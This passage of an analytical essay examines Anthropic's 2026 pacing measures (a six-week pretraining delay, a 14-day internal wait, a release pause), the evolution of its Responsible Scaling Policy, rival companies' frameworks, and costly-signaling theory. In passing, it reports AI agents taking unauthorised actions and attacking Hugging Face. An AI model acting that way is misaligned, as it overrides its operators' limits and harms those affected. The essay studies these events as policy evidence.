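Outsiders cannot easily check whether the delay is real. A commenter on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) wondered whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining other models and would have used its chips for the later stages of training anyway, which would make the delay part of a normal cycle. Another commenter thought an employee would expose such a deception. Electricity use at Anthropic's data centres would not be enough to tell, since the chips can stay busy with other work.

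Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training each model that "advances the frontier" before using it in research on more capable models. Lotz (2026) notes in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the company calls this an experiment. During those two weeks, its researchers must use an older and presumably less useful AI assistant. Anthropic decides which models advance the frontier, and only someone with access to its internal records could confirm that its researchers had waited.

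Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. Anthropic's own wait is about a sixth to a quarter as long. The difference makes sense if a longer wait would put Anthropic too far behind while rivals carried on, as the slack explanation predicts. But a leader trying to protect its position would also prefer the stricter rule to apply to everyone.

The pause on general releases is much easier to observe, because customers would notice a new model immediately, although they cannot know whether Anthropic has one ready to sell. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the company stopped releasing new advanced models to the public so that safety and security measures could keep up. During the pause, Anthropic gives up revenue and lets competitors offer a better product. But apart from the 14-day wait, it can use unreleased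 models in its own research, so its internal technology could move further ahead even if its public products lose their lead.

The embedded evaluators probably cause Anthropic the least delay and lost sales, but they make secrets harder to keep and could embarrass the company. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic has begun working with them. They could check the pretraining delay and the 14-day wait, which outsiders can't see.

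The public would still depend on what the evaluators could publish. METR's November report estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, but Anthropic's redactions make such findings hard for outsiders to check. If evaluators confirm a delay without showing their evidence, outsiders get some reassurance but have to trust both the evaluators and the company.

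### How much time the measures buy

Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because American frontier developers are rarely more than a few months apart, or more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If Anthropic had a three-month lead and stopped making progress for six weeks, it would lose almost half of that lead. At the average speed Epoch AI has measured since April 2024, a company that halted for six weeks would miss a gain of about 1.7 points on Epoch's index.

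The AI Futures Project estimates a far smaller effect on when dangerous capabilities arrive. Lifland writes that the pretraining delay postpones them by a median of only two to three days, though he thinks the project's model slightly underestimates the postponement. Two to three days is 5–7% of a six-week delay.

The difference arises because Anthropic's research continues. A large pretraining run mostly carries out a plan researchers have already worked out through many smaller experiments. They test new training methods and data mixtures on small models, then use the results to predict what will work at full size. They can continue this work during the delay, perhaps with some of the chips the large run would have used.

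Suppose Anthropic delays a three-month pretraining run by six weeks, from mid-November to the end of December. The run then finishes at the end of March instead of mid-February, but it can include discoveries from those six weeks, so the model is better than the one Anthropic would have produced in February. By April the company could be almost as far along as if it had never waited.

Anthropic loses six weeks in which it could have sold the new model and used it in research. But it can keep improving its existing models through later stages of training, and those models can help develop better methods. A delay can therefore disrupt a company's product schedule without postponing later dangers by much. Amodei's description and Lifland's estimate can both be reasonable, because Amodei compares six weeks with the gap between competitors, while Lifland estimates when dangerous systems will arrive.

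A 14-day wait could matter more because it limits the use of AI in the research itself. If researchers always have to use models at least two weeks old, every advance begins to help them later. That slows the next advance, which then also reaches them late. Two weeks matter more when AI is improving quickly. Lifland gives these estimates for two later milestones:

| Wait before using a new model in capabilities research | Delay until AI fully automates AI research | Delay until AI can automate nearly all white-collar work |
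|---|---|---|
| 14 days, kept throughout the period of rapid AI progress | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60–90 days, as Amodei proposes for a law | About 2 months | About 3.5–5 months |

These medians are very uncertain. The estimates for the longer wait are also based on the generous assumption that it begins in January 2027 and covers every small improvement. Anthropic's wait covers only models that advance the frontier, so it could achieve less if the company made a series of improvements too small to count as advancing it.

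Lifland's organisation would prefer to cap the computing power that companies use for AI research, which would restrict the small experiments that continue during a pretraining delay. Moving researchers to safety work could have a similar effect, and a commenter on StanislavKrym's post argued that Anthropic was moving a significant number of its researchers. That could slow the company more than the pretraining delay does, depending on how many people move and for how long.

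### Did it make sense to wait until 2026?

Amodei argues that slowing down in 2023 "made little sense" because developers could not have used the extra time well. The models of that period could not act coherently on their own or carry out serious deception or cyberattacks. He compares studying them for signs of future danger to learning human psychology from experiments on bacteria. Current models misbehave in ways that researchers can examine, so he thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. This is a version of the late-risk explanation and resembles the case for "burning the lead" at the last possible moment.

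The argument is convincing for some kinds of alignment research. Nobody could have studied the agents that attacked Hugging Face before they existed. An early pause might also have added little time overall if chips had kept improving during it and developers had caught up quickly afterward.

But some safety work doesn't require powerful models. In 2023 companies could have improved the security of their models' weights, evaluators could have learned how to work inside companies, and governments could have prepared laws and begun negotiations with China. Amodei himself writes that pacing would give society more time for public deliberation. 2023 might not have been the best time for a six-month pause, but a pause then could have helped with some of what he wants now.

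If new dangers explain the timing, companies with similarly capable models should have acted alike. OpenAI and Anthropic partly did, since both paused some training after their own models had taken unauthorised actions, and both introduced automatic ways to stop an agent. OpenAI acted on the danger from Astra while Anthropic still maintained that its own models needed no pause, so Anthropic was not the only company to act cautiously, though it talks about caution the most.

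Google is harder to fit into this account. Its best models were nearly as capable as Anthropic's in November, and Artificial Analysis described its release schedule as accelerating. Google announced no comparable pause in training. But the public learned about the other companies' pauses from the companies themselves, so Google may have slowed some work without disclosing it.

The pauses therefore followed accidents more closely than capability. A serious accident may have convinced managers that the danger was real, and it also threatened the company's reputation shortly before a planned stock market listing. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Nolan that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of companies' case-by-case decisions.

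Anthropic's November delay is a better test because no accident prompted it. No rival had announced a similar delay by early December, but five days is too little time to judge. The delay is harder to explain by slack, since OpenAI had already matched Anthropic on Epoch AI's index. Anthropic may have been relying on a private lead, because METR had found that its development was accelerating and it had kept a stronger model internal in August. It may instead have been willing to fall behind for a while.

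### Does pacing favour the company that is winning?

David Karpf, a critic of the technology industry, believes that Amodei's concern is genuine but secondary to his commercial ambitions. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Karpf argues that Anthropic is winning the race and that all of Amodei's proposals would benefit it. Mandatory evaluations, for example, would require competitors to adopt practices that Anthropic already has. Karpf also expects Anthropic to revise the proposals if they get in its way, which is a reasonable concern because its safety policy already includes a lead condition.

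Coordinated pacing would suit a leading company because it slows every company while leaving their order largely unchanged. Amodei presents this as an advantage in his September essay, writing that coordination would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". That helps explain why OpenAI and Google might agree too, but smaller companies could stay behind permanently. In the November delay, by contrast, Anthropic slows down whether or not its competitors do.

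Karpf also doubts that embedded evaluators can be independent. Banks accept government supervisors in their offices because the law requires it and regulators can punish them, but evaluators at Anthropic have no such power. If they earn far less than the employees around them, Karpf expects many to apply for jobs at the company. If Anthropic's backers pay them equally well, the evaluators have a reason to avoid offending those backers. He compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books before the energy company collapsed in 2001.

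An evaluator without legal power can still make secret violations harder. If Anthropic dismissed METR after an argument, other companies and the government would probably notice. This protection is weaker when Anthropic controls what METR may publish, and it does little against a company that openly changes its mind. Legal requirements would solve more of the problem, and Amodei also wants embedded evaluators to become mandatory.

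Karpf thinks a sufficiently worried company would have postponed its stock market listing. The listing did not directly speed up training, but it gave Anthropic a great deal of money to spend on it. At the prices used earlier, $81 billion would buy the computing for nearly 580 training runs of 10²⁶ operations. Public shareholders may also make it harder for the company to accept lower profits later. Anthropic could reply that a well-funded developer has more to spend on safety and more influence over its rivals, but that argument would justify raising almost any amount.

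Others see a business motive for pacing. Albergotti (2026), in *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models*, suggests that spending billions on a race for the most capable model "may not be the best sales pitch". If all developers trained fewer large models, they could cut one of their biggest costs without losing customers to one another. Thompson (2026), in *Frontier Overhangs*, allows that the calls for pacing may be sincere but argues that a slower pace would also help the leading companies strategically, by giving them time to reduce what he calls overhangs. In AI, the word usually means abilities that customers and products do not yet fully use.

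These commercial arguments explain a joint slowdown better than they explain Anthropic's decision to delay its own model. A company that waits alone saves little money if its chips keep running, and it gives competitors time to win its customers. The delay might still benefit Anthropic commercially if it persuaded governments to slow the rest of the industry or reassured businesses that buy AI.

Amodei replies to such criticism in his November essay, writing that Anthropic has "given up revenue or substantial chunks of our commercial lead" many times. He also argues that a leading company has more power to improve the industry's standards, because competitors copy practices that attract employees and customers. By this argument, a company has to stay near the front for its restraint to have much influence. Amodei admits that being ahead also speeds up the field.

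Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, accepts only part of this defence. He thinks Anthropic sometimes does the right thing to its own disadvantage, sometimes doesn't, and sometimes has little choice. He also objects that Anthropic encourages others to race towards superintelligence as well as to adopt better practices, and he thinks even the best of those practices are inadequate. Some people inside the company have had similar doubts. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who left Anthropic, said that neither it nor OpenAI was acting responsibly.

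Investors did not treat the November measures as a serious loss. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day Amodei announced them, Ortutay reported. A single day's trading so soon after a listing is weak evidence, and other news may have moved the price. Investors may also have expected the measures to attract cautious customers or lead to rules that Anthropic could easily meet. But if they had expected Anthropic to lose its position in six weeks, the shares would more likely have fallen.

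## Do commitments last when competition tightens?

When Anthropic decided on its November delay, it knew roughly what it would lose by waiting six weeks. A promise about future models is harder to keep, because a company makes it before knowing how much it will have to give up or how close its rivals will be. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary rules for handling catastrophic risks, is the most useful case because the company has published every version since 2023 and, in that time, went from trailing OpenAI to sometimes leading it.

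### The pause Anthropic promised in 2023

The first version took effect on September 19, 2023, six months after OpenAI released GPT-4. It sorted models into AI Safety Levels, based on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous germs. Each higher level required stronger security and stricter testing. Anthropic placed its best model, Claude 2, at level 2. A level 3 model would substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse or show early signs of being able to copy itself and survive without human help.

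Anthropic (2023) promised to pause training or delay releases "whenever our scaling ability outstrips our ability to comply with the safety procedures". It also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause.

The company planned to test a model every time its effective compute, a measure that combines computing power with better training methods, grew fourfold. The tests were supposed to give a warning at one-sixth of the dangerous level. If the danger began at 600 units, for example, the warning would begin at 100. A model that passed at 99 units would be tested again at 396, well short of 600, so training could not reach the dangerous level unnoticed as long as the tests worked.

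Anthropic allowed itself one exception, for an extreme emergency such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. Even then it would act only in consultation with governments. Ordinary competition did not qualify. When Anthropic judged how much danger its own model added, it would exclude other companies' language models from the comparison, because other models posing a risk "does not mean it is acceptable for ours to."

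### How the exceptions grew

In October 2024 Anthropic reported a few small breaches of its own policy. It had finished one round of tests three days late, and its tests in one area were not designed to establish the sixfold margin the policy required. The second version of the policy lengthened the interval between tests from three months to six and no longer specified the margin.

Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that that version also widened the emergency exception. Anthropic could now lower its safeguards if any other developer without equivalent protection passed, or was about to pass, a danger threshold and so put the world at serious risk. Anthropic reasoned that in this situation "the incremental increase in risk attributable to us would be small". If it did so, it would have to acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to regulate. A year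 earlier, Anthropic had rejected this kind of comparison with rivals because it could lead to a race to the bottom.

On May 14, 2025, Anthropic narrowed its level 3 security standard so that the standard no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders stealing a model. Eight days later it launched Claude Opus 4, the first model it protected with level 3 safeguards. Anthropic said that the main biological danger came from many users getting around a model's filters, and that theft by a few employees would hardly affect this danger. That may be correct, but the change also made the standard easier to meet just before it first applied.

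Version 3.0, of February 24, 2026, dropped the general promise to pause. Anthropic was then at or near the front, and it had its first Mythos-class models that month. It thus made its strongest promise while it was behind and weakened that promise after catching up, the reverse of what the slack explanation predicts. A better explanation is how much Anthropic expected the promise to constrain it. In 2023 the most demanding safeguards were a distant prospect, but in 2026 Anthropic wanted to rewrite the rules before its models needed those safeguards.

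### What the policy says now

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy took effect on July 8, 2026, and Anthropic still listed it as current when it updated its policy page on December 2. The clause headed "Anthropic in the lead" requires the company to delay only if it has developed or is about to develop a "highly capable" model and has "clear evidence that no other competitor will soon develop such a model".

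If both conditions hold, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) requires a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The company says it will "delay AI development and deployment as needed to achieve this", but only "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead".

A model counts as highly capable if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times their cost. It also counts if AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly because AI is doing much of the research. Doubling means making two years of progress in one, so if effective compute normally grew ninefold in a year, it would have to grow about 81-fold.

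Anthropic clarified in July that its threshold is crossed only if AI speeds up the overall trend in progress. Suppose that progress would have slowed to half its usual rate without AI, but AI kept it steady. AI would then have doubled the rate of progress, yet Anthropic would not consider the threshold crossed. It argues that a steady trend may continue, while the threshold is meant for the start of a dramatic acceleration.

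Under a second clause, if every competitor that has, or is close to having, a highly capable model can show that it has contained the risk, Anthropic will match or exceed their precautions and delay its own work until it can. Under a third, it will make a significant effort to copy a rival's better safeguard if the cost is similar, but will not necessarily delay its work.

These clauses do not cover a close race with one careless competitor. Suppose Anthropic and OpenAI reach the threshold in the same month, and a third developer with weak safeguards is two months behind. Anthropic is not clearly ahead, and not all of its competitors are careful, so neither promise to delay applies. This situation is likely, since leads now last weeks.

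Anthropic remains free to pause in cases the clauses do not cover. In a passage added in April, it says it would "strongly consider" doing so, but its managers would still make the decision.

The lead clause resembles the leader's strategy in Fudenberg and Koh's pacing equilibrium, a strategy that can be profitable even for a purely commercial company. That makes the clause more believable, but it also means Anthropic might do much the same without it.

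### Anthropic's reasons for the change

Anthropic's main argument is that catastrophic risk depends on what all developers do. If a careful company stopped and the others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic acknowledged in the policy that this had not happened yet.

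Anthropic (2026) adds that its thresholds proved hard to apply. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer show that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that it was high. The company supported a long laboratory trial to assess the risk, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. Evidence this unclear was unlikely to persuade other companies or governments to act.

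The higher safety levels also seemed out of reach for a single company. The research organisation RAND had concluded that security that could stop the most skilled state hackers was "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined its future levels to be easy to meet, but it thought this would defeat their purpose.

Another reason was that the old policy discouraged honesty about dangerous capabilities. Williams and Freund explain that declaring that a model had crossed a threshold could require very expensive safeguards or even a pause, so Anthropic had an incentive not to declare it. Two weeks before the rewrite, the company decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but admitted that ruling this out was becoming difficult and required more subjective judgement than it would have liked.

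The new policy reduces this incentive at lower levels of capability but does not remove it. If Anthropic were clearly ahead, declaring its model highly capable would still trigger its promise to delay, and Anthropic itself decides whether to declare that.

### Did Anthropic break its word?

Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise the policy, so the rewrite followed the policy's own procedure. Critics object that employees had described the policy as much more binding than that. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz quotes Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, earlier rebuking a critic who doubted it was clear when the company would pause. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, recalls employees telling him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company.

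Mowshowitz says people relied on such assurances and Anthropic benefited from their trust. He compares the episode with an earlier one, in which people believed Anthropic would not push forward the frontier of AI capabilities and the company did little to correct them. He now thinks that "there are no commitments, only statements of intent".

Habryka calls Anthropic's old rules unworkable and thinks that the company was right to abandon them, but that people should still hold it accountable for breaking its promise. Mowshowitz also doesn't think the promise alone was reason enough to keep the rules, and he credits Anthropic with announcing the change before it had to choose between pausing and breaking them.

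Williams and Freund, of the research organisation GovAI, had mixed views on Anthropic dropping its commitment to pause. They first reacted negatively because the change makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. They also worry that other companies will use the change as an excuse, since 11 of them had adopted similar frameworks. Their view improved as they studied the details. They already doubted that Anthropic would have paused, and they prefer an honest statement of limits to a promise the company would not keep.

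Williams and Freund also value two additions. Anthropic now publishes a report every three to six months on the overall risk from its models, including some it uses only internally, and it keeps a public list of safety goals. But Anthropic mostly sets the goals and grades the results itself, and Williams and Freund think it could have made more firm promises without giving up much, such as a minimum number of staff for the work.

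One of Anthropic's non-binding goals was to find weaknesses in its biological weapons filters at least as well as all the participants in its public reward programme. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that Anthropic met this goal with an automated system on October 6, 2026, almost three months early. A non-binding goal can therefore lead to useful work, though this one did not require Anthropic to slow down.

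### Was the November delay the lead condition at work?

Public evidence doesn't show that the six-week delay was an application of the lead clause, although a leading company did wait in order to improve safety. The clause would apply only if the company had a highly capable model and there was clear evidence that no competitor would have one soon. OpenAI had already matched Anthropic's best public model, and nothing Anthropic has made public establishes a large private lead.

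METR found that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, but the finding covered only well-specified tasks. The other half of the policy's test requires the pace of progress to double across AI capabilities as a whole, compared with the fastest sustained pace before AI contributed much to research.

In his November essay, Amodei presents the measures as voluntary steps towards principles that he wants in legislation. Most likely, Anthropic used its general freedom to pause and the lead clause played no part. If so, the delay shows that the company will sometimes wait when no promise requires it to, but not whether it would keep the promise if its managers wanted to continue.

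Anthropic had other reasons to act. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reported that the announcement came amid growing criticism from the AI safety community, once the company's closest ally. Mowshowitz had promised in April to admit he was wrong if Anthropic ever paused "for an extended period, in a way that is importantly costly", and the six-week delay is a borderline case of such a pause.

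Anthropic plans a policy framework on the pace of AI development by January 15, 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026). The framework may provide more evidence on whether commitments last when competition tightens.

### How other developers' promises depend on rivals

Other leading developers have also written their competitors into their safety frameworks.

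| Company and version | Usual rule | How rivals can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Keeps its current level of safeguards | Promises a delay only if it is clearly ahead or if all relevant rivals are careful |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Applies the safeguards in its framework | May lower them if a rival has an equally dangerous system without comparable protection |
| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | Recommends safeguards for the whole industry | May not adopt some of them if other developers do not |
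| Meta, February 2025 | Holds back models that would uniquely enable a catastrophe | Can treat a model as less dangerous if people could do the same harm without it |

OpenAI set the most detailed conditions for lowering its safeguards in response to a rival. It must rigorously confirm what the rival has done, conclude that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announce the change, and remain more protective than the rival. Google DeepMind's clause is looser. It describes some safeguards as worth much less to society if only one company adopts them, but does not set out a similar procedure for relaxing them.

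OpenAI's clause works partly like a lead condition, although it never mentions a lead. The first company to build a dangerous system has to apply its full safeguards, because no careless rival has such a system yet. It can use the clause to loosen those safeguards only after such a rival catches up.

A commitment to stay more protective than a careless rival is also a weak guarantee. If two careful companies have safeguards that score 90 out of 100 and a third company's score 20, both careful companies could drop to 25 and still be more protective than the third. OpenAI's condition on overall risk is supposed to prevent this, but OpenAI itself would judge whether it meets that condition.

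### OpenAI's promises of 2018 and 2023

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" any safety-conscious project that shared its values and came close to building artificial general intelligence before OpenAI did. Artificial general intelligence is AI that can do most economically valuable work better than people. OpenAI suggested that a typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance that the project would succeed within two years.

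OpenAI was behind Google when it made this promise, and it had no products to withdraw. Keeping the promise now would mean giving up far more, because a company with more than a billion users would have to help a competitor. OpenAI would also decide whether that competitor was safe enough and close enough. Anthropic caught up with or passed OpenAI several times in 2026, and OpenAI continued to compete.

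OpenAI was in a much stronger position in July 2023, when GPT-4 led every public rival. It promised a new team 20% of the computing power it had "secured to date", over four years. The team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, was to work out how to control AI systems much more intelligent than people.

The pledge covered a share of the computing power OpenAI had already secured, not what it would add later, so it was smaller than it sounded. Suppose OpenAI had secured 100 units, so that the team was due 20. If the company used 100 units in the first year and doubled its use every year, it would use 1,500 over the four years. The team's 20 units would be 1.3% of that.

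Even so, OpenAI seems to have fallen far short. Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Fortune reported that month, citing people familiar with the team, that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips and never came close to providing the promised share.

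OpenAI was in the lead for most of the team's existence, so a shrinking lead cannot be the main reason the pledge failed. The team had to compete with OpenAI's product teams for chips, which were scarce even at the leading company.

### Google's weapons ban and Anthropic's refusal

Google promised in June 2018 that it would not develop AI for weapons or for surveillance that violated international norms. Thousands of employees had protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used Google's AI to analyse drone footage. Google was among the strongest AI developers and earned very little from the military, so it gave up little at the time.

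Google removed the ban on February 4, 2025. In a post explaining the new principles, Google executives Demis Hassabis and James Manyika cited global competition for leadership in AI and argued that democracies should lead. By then OpenAI had dropped its general ban on military use, and Meta had opened its Llama models to US defence agencies. Google's ban had lasted more than six years, longer than its reluctance to release a chatbot, but the company gave it up once military work was worth more and its rivals were willing to do it.

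Anthropic faced a similar choice a year later over its limits on mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. It had a Pentagon agreement worth up to $200 million. In February 2026 the Defense Department demanded the right to use Claude for any lawful purpose and gave Anthropic until February 27 to agree. Anthropic refused to lift either limit.

President Trump then ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. The Defense Department's supply chain risk label also threatened the company's business with defence contractors. Anthropic sued, and told the court that the measures could cost it billions of dollars in revenue that year. OpenAI signed its own deal with the department and, Axios reported, claimed to share many of Anthropic's concerns. But critics thought the deal left broad room for military use, including surveillance.

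In March a federal judge in San Francisco temporarily blocked the label and the president's order. In April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a separate designation under another law. The rulings let Anthropic, which had kept both limits, work with other agencies but excluded it from Defense Department contracts while the lawsuits continued.

The refusal came three days after Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, and it is hard to explain both decisions with the same argument. Anthropic dropped the promise partly because less careful developers would continue if it paused. The same was true of military work, where a competitor replaced Anthropic almost immediately, but Anthropic still refused.

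One difference is that refusing a customer costs a company revenue but leaves its research intact, while a company that pauses for long could lose its place at the frontier. The military limits were also specific, so it would have been obvious if Anthropic had dropped them under pressure. The refusal also attracted new users, although Anthropic could not have counted on that.

### How well did companies keep their White House commitments?

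A few prominent promises cannot show how companies behave in general. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, assessed all 16 companies that signed the commitments the White House introduced in July 2023. They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company has outsiders test its models for dangerous behaviour. They looked for answers in what the companies had published by the end of 2024.

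OpenAI scored highest with 83.3%, or 25 of 30 points, followed by Anthropic with 80.0% and Google with 76.7%. Apple scored lowest with 13.3%. The average across all 16 companies was about 53%. The seven that signed in July 2023 averaged 69.0%, compared with 44.6% for the eight that signed in September. Apple did not sign until July 2024.

The companies did worst on protecting their models' weights from theft, where 11 of the 16 scored zero. The paper gives the average for this commitment as 17% in one place and 22.9% in another. Only the lower figure is possible, because none of the other five scored above 66.7%. Wang and colleagues gave credit only for public evidence, so a zero may also mean that a company keeps its security arrangements secret.

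The higher scores of the early signatories do not show that a lead makes companies keep their promises. The White House approached the most prominent developers first. These companies had more staff to write safety documents, and several of the commitments, such as testing for biological and cyber risks, suited work they already did. Wang and colleagues suggest that the commitments fitted the first group's business practices better. They did not measure what each company was doing before it signed, so a high score could reflect practices the company already had.

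Six of the seven early signatories also belong to the Frontier Model Forum, which publishes guidance on meeting such commitments. The seventh, the start-up Inflection, scored 36.7%, the same as several companies that signed later. Meta and Amazon each scored 66.7%, though neither led the field. Company size and forum membership therefore explain the scores at least as well as a lead does. A better test would follow the same companies as their leads grew and shrank.

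Some points also required no effort. Companies that did not produce images or audio automatically passed the questions about labelling AI-generated media, which helped make labelling the best-scoring commitment. The wording was often vague too. Two researchers scored every company separately and initially agreed on 363 of the 480 answers.

For the December 2025 edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index*, a panel of experts graded eight companies using public information and the companies' answers to a survey. Anthropic and OpenAI received a C+ and Google DeepMind a C. Meta, xAI and the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Z.ai received a D, and Alibaba a D−. No company scored higher than a D for its plans to prevent a catastrophic loss of control.

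The three leaders ranked highest again, but Meta did much worse than in the White House study. The index gives more weight to preparations for extreme risks, so a company's rank depends partly on what the assessors measure. The three leaders also publish the most about safety, which helps them in both comparisons.

### What happened in the chemical industry

Researchers have studied voluntary commitments for longer in other industries than in AI. In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the chemical industry's reputation. The industry's main American trade association responded in 1989 with Responsible Care, a programme of safety and environmental standards. Members had to adopt the standards, but the association did not publish individual companies' performance or expel those that fell short.

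Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested the programme in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000). They used the government's record of toxic releases from 1987 to 1996 and gave more weight to the more dangerous chemicals. They compared each company's emissions with the emissions expected from factories of the same size in the same line of business.

Companies that polluted more than similar companies were more likely to join the programme. After it began, members improved more slowly than non-members. King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation is hard to maintain without explicit penalties, because a company can benefit from the programme's good reputation without doing what it requires.

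Members and non-members may have differed in ways the study did not capture. In *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* (2013), Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger adjusted for the kinds of companies that chose to join. They found that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16% on average, compared with similar plants outside the programme.

Chemical emissions are much easier to measure than the safety of an AI model. King and Lenox could check the members' promises only because federal law required factories to report their releases, whether or not their owners had joined. Wang and colleagues had to rely on what AI companies chose to publish, so a company that disclosed little could receive the same score as one that did little.

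## How much should an observer discount a pledge made from the lead?

It takes years to find out whether companies keep their promises, and AI companies supply most of the evidence themselves. An observer who has to judge sooner can ask whether a company that did not mean the promise would still have made it. Economists first worked out this reasoning for job applicants.

### What makes a signal informative

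An employer cannot tell how productive an applicant will be, and every applicant has a reason to claim high productivity. In *Job Market Signaling*, Spence (1973) showed that education can separate more productive workers from less productive ones even if it teaches them nothing useful, as long as the more productive workers find it easier to get.

In his example, poor workers produce 1 unit and good workers produce 2. Education of amount y costs a poor worker y and a good worker y/2. The employer pays 2 to anyone who meets an education requirement and 1 to everyone else. Meeting the requirement raises a worker's pay by 1, so a poor worker will study only if the requirement is below 1, while a good worker will study if it is below 2. If the requirement is between 1 and 2, only good workers study, and the employer can tell the two types apart.

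The same reasoning applies to AI companies that delay a model. Suppose a reputation for caution is worth $100 million to any company, and each week of delay costs a self-serving company $20 million but a sincere one $10 million, because it values the safety work it does in the meantime. The self-serving company will wait up to five weeks and the sincere one up to ten, so a six-week delay is good evidence of sincerity.

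Suppose that being in the lead halves both costs, because customers have no better model to switch to. The self-serving company will then wait up to ten weeks and the sincere one up to twenty. Both would accept a six-week delay, so a leader can prove its sincerity only with a longer one, such as twelve weeks, which is more than either company would accept without a lead.

This assumes that both kinds of company gain equally from being trusted. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) explains why that may be wrong. It examines how the United States, if it gained far more powerful AI than other countries, could convince them that it would not use that AI to threaten their survival. A government that planned to threaten them would gain the most from being trusted, because its rivals would leave it alone until it was ready. It would therefore be willing to give up at least as much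 for their trust as a peaceful government would.

A company that hoped to use its reputation to win a law shutting out competitors could be in a similar position. If trust were worth $300 million to a self-serving company without a lead, that company would wait up to 15 weeks, while the sincere company would wait only ten. The sincere company could then no longer set itself apart with any delay it would accept.

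### Four ways to pay for a promise

Political scientists also use this idea to study threats and promises between countries. Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, distinguished two kinds of costly signal. Leaders can tie their hands, for example by making a public promise that voters will punish them for breaking, or they can sink costs by spending money upfront, as when they mobilise troops. In his model, leaders never bluff with either kind, and on average they do better by tying their hands. Fearon acknowledged that the reasoning that rules out bluffing does not seem to work in every real crisis.

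Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, added two more kinds of costly signal by distinguishing when the sender incurs the cost and whether that cost depends on the sender's later actions. CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, applied all four kinds to AI in its 2023 report *Decoding Intentions*.

| Kind of cost | When the company pays | AI example |
|---|---|---|
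| Tying hands | Later, if it breaks the promise | It publicly commits to testing its models, and critics can hold it to the text |
| Sunk costs | Now, whatever it does later | It builds an expensive facility for testing models |
| Instalment costs | Later, whatever it does | It signs a long contract for continuing outside checks on its models |
| Reducible costs | Now, but it can recover some of the money by keeping the promise | It invests in models that are easier to interpret, which makes the safety checks it has promised cheaper |

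The report's case study of private companies includes Anthropic's delay of the first Claude. Helen Toner, who co-wrote the report, was on OpenAI's board at the time. The New York Times reported that Altman complained to her that the report seemed to criticise OpenAI while praising Anthropic. Companies evidently care how outsiders read these signals.

CSET defines a costly signal as one whose sender loses something if it backs down. That definition fits tied hands, but not sunk or instalment costs, which a company bears whether or not it backs down. Those costs may reveal what the company currently wants, but they give it no reason to keep its promise later. Tied hands and reducible costs do give it a reason, because breaking the promise makes the company worse off.

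Quek tested how people react to each kind of cost in experiments with 1,707 American adults. Participants read about a country that threatened war over a disputed territory and learned that the threat had cost it 0, 2 or 10 on a ten-point scale. For three of the four kinds, a cost of 10 made the threat more believable than one that cost nothing, but a cost of 2 did not. Reducible costs made the threat more believable even at 2. The experiments measured what people believe about military threats, which may differ from what they should believe about a company's promise to hold back.

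A deposit is a simple form of reducible cost. Patell and Guest suggest that a country could place assets in escrow with a third party and lose them if it broke its commitment. An AI company that promised a six-week delay could deposit $200 million and get it back once evaluators confirmed that it had waited. At a 5% rate, the company would give up about $1.2 million in interest by keeping its word. It would lose the whole deposit if it skipped the delay, but it might still skip it if doing so were worth $300 million.

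Patell and Guest give two reasons why even an honest signal can lose its value. The balance of power may change, making a penalty that looks large today trivial. A $200 million deposit would have been a large sum for Anthropic in 2022, but not after it raised $81 billion in 2026. Intentions can also change, either because people want different things once they have more power or because other people take over. The two leaders of OpenAI's safety team left ten months after the company promised the team a fifth of its computing power. An observer who judged their intentions correctly in 2023 would still have misjudged what the company would do.

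### What a company does when it has promised nothing

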